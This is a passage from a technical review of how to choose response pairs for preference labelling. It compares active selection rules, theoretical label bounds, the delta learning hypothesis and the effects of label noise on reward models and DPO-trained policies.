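Zhao and Jun start with a fixed pool of pairs and want a reward model that picks the better response in every pair. As in the linear reward model described earlier, a pair with feature difference d has a true reward gap of w·d. The labels collected so far give an estimate of each gap and a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the true gap.

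Suppose the interval for one pair runs from 1 to 5 and the interval for another runs from −0.3 to 0.7. A rule that reduces the largest uncertainty would label the first pair, because its interval is four times as wide. But that interval lies entirely above zero, so the winner is already known and only the second pair still needs labels.

The design objective puts this into a formula. It chooses the share λ of labels that each pair receives so as to minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

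√(dᵀH⁻¹d) / |w·d|, where H = Σ λ p(1−p) d dᵀ.

H is the Fisher information per label, so the numerator is proportional to the standard error of the estimated gap. Older designs minimise that error alone. This objective divides it by the true gap, so a pair with a tenth of the gap needs a standard error a tenth as large to reach the same ratio. Labels on other pairs with the same features also reduce that error, so the objective doesn't require every label to go to a near-tie.

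Nobody knows w in advance, so the algorithm re-estimates it in rounds and drops the pairs whose winner has become clear. Let ρ* be the square of the smallest value that the objective can reach. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm ends with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and the leading term in the number of labels is ρ* times logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun also prove that any equally reliable method needs, on average, at least

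8κρ* × log(1/(2.4δ)) labels, where κ = σ(B)(1 − σ(B))

and B is the largest true gap in the pool. The factor 8κ is 0.84 when B is 2 and 0.14 when B is 4, so the two limits match less closely when the pool contains wide gaps. The full guarantee is also far from a practical budget. It includes a warm-up phase that grows with the square of the number of features, and with 2,000 features this phase alone would take billions of labels.

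A simpler greedy rule labels the pair with the largest value of

(half the width of the interval) − |estimated gap|.

In an example with 100 pairs that share no features, 99 have a gap of 1 and one has a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that chooses pairs only by interval width needs about 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs about 200, because the width rule keeps selecting pairs that are already settled.

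Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's published human labels, choosing 50 pairs at a time and training only a linear layer on a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the greedy rule's pairs predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen by five other rules. They then used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models rated the greedy rule's picks above those of every other rule, although some differences were within the margin of error.

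Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gap and ignoring the interval worked less well. On Anthropic's data, this rule started slowly and caught up only near the end. In an artificial pool of 100 pairs, the 40 near-ties differed from one another in very few features. The rule selected these pairs for labeling, so the labels gave little information about the other features, and it did much worse than every other method.

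Shen and colleagues had earlier tested both extremes, using a fixed reward model to label the pairs. The most accurate and stable reward models came from choosing pairs that maximised the determinant of the Fisher information, which is larger when features vary and predicted gaps in quality are moderate. Choosing the smallest or the largest predicted gaps gave less accurate reward models. All the rules worked better when they could compare responses to different prompts, and the smallest-gap rule improved most. This fits the Fisher information formula, because two equally good responses to different prompts differ in many more features than two equally good responses to the same prompt.

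Under Zhao and Jun's goal, a mistake on a near-tie counts as much as any other mistake. When two responses differ by 0.1 points, it takes about 1,600 labels to establish which is better, but a policy that learns the wrong order loses only 0.1 points. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy, and they leave open how a more accurate reward model would affect one.

### Choosing two responses out of thirty

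*ActiveUltraFeedback* tests selection rules by what their pairs do to both a reward model and a policy. Its pipeline handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. Thirty open models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, answer every prompt. As in UltraFeedback, each follows a principle picked at random.
2. An epistemic network, here an ensemble of 20 small networks on a frozen language model, scores every response. The average is the current estimate of quality, and the spread gives an interval around it.
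3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. A judge, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, grades both from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback. The pipeline averages the five possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, so ties are rare. The response with the higher overall score wins.
5. The ensemble trains on the labels collected so far, and the next 64 prompts begin.

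The researchers compared nine rules. Four ignore the ensemble:

- Random picks any two responses.
- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst.
- The original UltraFeedback rule has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three.
- DeltaQwen always prefers the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's response to the 0.6-billion-parameter one's, without asking the judge.

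Three rules come from research on finding the best option through paired comparisons. Two of them, InfoMax and double Thompson sampling, are versions of the rules that Google DeepMind compared in 2024. The third, MaxMinLCB, picks the response with the highest worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the opponent against which that chance is lowest.

The last two rules are new and look for a large difference. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random score from each response's interval and takes the response with the highest, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair A and B with the largest value of

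σ(top of A's interval − bottom of B's interval),

which is A's chance of winning on the most optimistic reading. Both rules need the judge to score only two responses per prompt, whereas MaxMin needs 30.

The researchers used each rule's pairs to train two models from the same 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. One was an ordinary reward model, tested on RewardBench 2. The other was a policy trained with direct preference optimisation and tested on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2. The table shows gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the rules ordered by the average gap in the judge's scores.

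| Rule | Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap | Gain, fine-tuned model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
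| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |

All four rules that chose pairs with a quality gap above 1.6 improved the fine-tuned model by at least 0.111, and none of the rules with a gap below 1 improved it by more than 0.046. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses but paired them with others almost as good.

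The label savings were also larger for fine-tuning than for reward modeling. The policy did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 from the rules whose pairs had small quality gaps. A reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of about a third. AlpacaEval 2 exaggerates the difference in fine-tuning because its scores moved much more than those on the other benchmarks. Without it, DRTS gained 0.083 and Random 0.036.

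Another test kept DRTS as the rule but varied the pool of models. The fine-tuned model gained 0.112 with all 30 models in the pool, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and 0.017 with only the 15 largest. A pool of only strong models had few poor responses to pair with the good ones.

### No rule was best for both uses

*ActiveUltraFeedback* repeats the comparison on four collections of prompts. No rule produced both the best fine-tuned model and the best reward model in any collection. DeltaQwen was best for fine-tuning in three collections and worst for reward models in all four. InfoMax was worse than random pairs for fine-tuning in all four, but slightly better for reward models in three.

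The researchers attribute the poor performance of reward models trained on DeltaQwen's pairs to the fact that the pairs always come from the same two models. A reward model can do well on such pairs by recognising the larger model's style, which doesn't help it judge other models' responses. A policy can still improve by learning to answer more like the larger model. InfoMax mostly picks responses from small, erratic models. The varied mistakes in these responses may help a reward model recognise faults, but a policy has few good answers to learn from.

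It is uncertain whether DRTS and DeltaUCB train better reward models than random pairs do, although they look like a good compromise in the table. Over five repeated runs, their average reward model gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from the single run with random pairs. Their average fine-tuning gains were also lower than in the table, at 0.114 and 0.101, but still more than twice the gain from random pairs. The researchers tuned the ensemble's settings separately for reward modeling and fine-tuning, so a team that labels one set of pairs for both may not get both of the gains in the table.

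The advantage in fine-tuning also depends on the training method. With SimPO, a relative of direct preference optimisation that needs no reference model, training on random pairs produced a gain of 0.166, compared with 0.181 for DRTS. Repeated SimPO runs varied by about as much as this difference of 0.015, so it could be chance. Wide gaps in quality mattered most with direct preference optimisation, although DRTS reached its best results with fewer pairs under the other methods too.

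Han and colleagues give more evidence that an accurate reward model and a good policy are separate goals. In a simulation with 12 features, they compared their method for choosing pairs, which aims to improve the final policy, with Dope, which aims to rank responses accurately. The gap between the trained policy and the best possible one was 4% to 44% smaller with their method than with Dope, depending on the number of labels.

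### Learning from two weak responses

DRTS and DeltaUCB build on a finding from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The hypothesis is that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes.

For the main experiment, they replaced the data used to train Tülu 3. In the original data, GPT-4o had scored responses from strong models, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one for every rejected response. Nobody judged the pairs. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with direct preference optimisation and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks:

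| Model or training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, no further training | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, no further training | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B before preference training | 57.2 |
| Trained to prefer Qwen 1.5B to Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Trained to prefer Qwen 3B to Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Trained on the original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The policy ended about six points above the model that wrote its preferred responses. It gained two points even when those responses came from a model 11 points weaker than the policy.

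Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the pairs of responses from the 3B and 1.5B models. It chose the larger model's response 80.5% of the time, so it disagreed with about one in five of the original labels, which always favored the larger model. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from the original labels. Preference training can evidently work even when many labels are doubtful, as long as the preferred responses are better on average.

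They proved a version of this for a simple classifier. Let a₀, a_c and a_r measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the truth, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The useful part of the training signal is

(a_c − a_r) × (1 − a₀²).

The useful training signal from a pair of responses depends on the difference between the two teacher models that wrote them, so both teachers can be worse than the student. The student improves as long as this signal outweighs the part of the teachers' errors that reinforces its own. With many features, the teachers' errors rarely coincide with the student's. The same pair gives a weaker training signal as the student improves.

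To find out how large the difference should be, Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models. Results improved until the larger model's average score was about 0.55 points above the smaller one's, on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Most of the gaps in *ActiveUltraFeedback* aren't comparable with this figure because they subtract the loser's score from the winner's. The 0.55-point gap, like the paper's gap for DeltaQwen, is an average over all response pairs, including those where the smaller model gave the better answer.

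The policy got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The paired responses were close in quality, and both were far better than the policy's own. Training made both responses less probable, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid good answers. The same problem might have contributed to the poor result for DRTS with only the 15 largest models.

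A clear difference also sets no limit on how far the policy moves in the preferred direction. In a toy experiment, a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer was trained on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two. Afterward it averaged 81.1 headings and turned nearly every word into one. The poor results with unjudged GPT-4o responses in Wang and colleagues' safety experiment suggest that the difference also has to be in the quality the developer wants.

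### When one label in ten is wrong

Suppose annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, but record the opposite of their choice 10% of the time. If p is the chance that they prefer the better response, the chance that the label favours it is

q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The table shows how this affects two uses of a label. The information column shows how much one label reveals about the exact size of the gap, if the team knows the error rate. The push column shows how strongly one label moves the policy, on average, towards the better response at the start of direct preference optimisation, when the policy's implied gap is zero and the push equals q − 0.5.

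| True gap | Labels favouring the better response, no errors | With 10% errors | Information, with errors | Push, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 73% | 68% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 0.002 | 0.39 |

Both results can therefore hold. For the same feature difference, a near-tie gives the most information about the reward weights, which Zhao and Jun's reward model needs. A pair with a gap of 4 gives almost none, but on average it pushes an untrained policy in the right direction about ten times as strongly as a pair with a gap of 0.2. Of 100 labels, 89 push the policy the right way and 11 the wrong way at a gap of 4, compared with 54 and 46 at a gap of 0.2. This advantage fades as the policy learns, because the average push falls to zero once the gap implied by the policy matches the labels.

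Label errors shrink the gaps in quality that a reward model learns, especially wide ones, if the model doesn't account for those errors. Such a model fits a gap of log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that a label favors the better response. A true gap of 4 becomes 2.0, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.8, and no gap can appear larger than 2.2. The responses stay in the same order, which is enough to choose the best of several. But in reinforcement learning, the policy would gain too little from correcting its worst faults compared with making small improvements.

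Random labeling errors average out over many labels, but consistent biases do not. In a simulation for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley–Terry noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and results still improved with more labels in roughly the predicted way, though the researchers suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons. By contrast, if a judge adds 0.3 points to the longer response, it will reverse a true gap of 0.1 whenever the worse response is longer, however many labels the team collects. The same bias will never reverse a gap of 2, so a rule that selects near-ties favors the pairs whose labels the bias can determine.

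Real labeling mistakes also cluster on close pairs, as the Llama 2 results suggested when they broke down reward model accuracy by strength of preference. Suppose half the pool consists of near-ties with 19% of labels wrong and the other half of clear pairs with 1% wrong. The error rate is 10% across the whole pool, but 19% for a team that labels only near-ties and 1% for a team that labels only clear pairs.

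*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports results consistent with this. Its researchers trained one model on each of three sets of 5,000 pairs, with score gaps of 1, 2, and 3 or more. On SysBench, a test of following instructions, the models met 80.9%, 82.9% and 83.2% of the requirements. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the closest pairs. The researchers attribute this to the judge's occasional errors.

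In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), reward models became less accurate as more of their training pairs had a near-even chance of either label. The experiment created these pairs by replacing the true chances with random values between 40% and 60%, so their labels no longer reflected the reward. The result shows that corrupted labels harm reward models, but it doesn't show that the warning extends to genuine near-ties that annotators judge honestly.

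Discarding every pair that annotators find close would also lose some of the most important pairs. Pukdee and Balcan give the example of a correct solution and a plausible near-miss. The true gap in quality is large, but a hurried annotator may think the two answers are equally good. More time or a second opinion would make the label reliable, whereas choosing responses further apart in quality would only replace the pair with an easier one.

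### Wide gaps in later rounds

*ActiveUltraFeedback* could choose from models of very different strength, but a team in its fifth round that samples only from its current policy has mostly good responses of similar quality, much like the pool of the 15 largest models. The team can widen the gap by taking the rejected response from a weaker model in the same family, but this may help little by that stage. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through full post-training, to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose only from 63.9 to 64.3.

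Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, propose a different measure for choosing fine-tuning pairs. They compare a reward model's gap between two responses with the gap implied by the policy's own probabilities, and favour pairs where the policy's gap falls furthest short. If the reward model puts two responses 3 points apart, a policy with an implied gap of 0.2 can learn much from the pair, while one with an implied gap of 2.9 can learn almost nothing. Training on pairs chosen this way worked better than training on pairs chosen by either gap alone, including when the policy had written the responses itself.

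Choosing pairs with a large reward gap still relies on that gap being real. *Less is More* (2025) reports that the pairs one strong reward model scored furthest apart could be ambiguous according to another with similar benchmark results. The paper therefore combines gaps from several sources before choosing pairs. Human labels would also expose a false gap, but under DeltaQwen and other rules that assume which response is better, the model would be trained on it.
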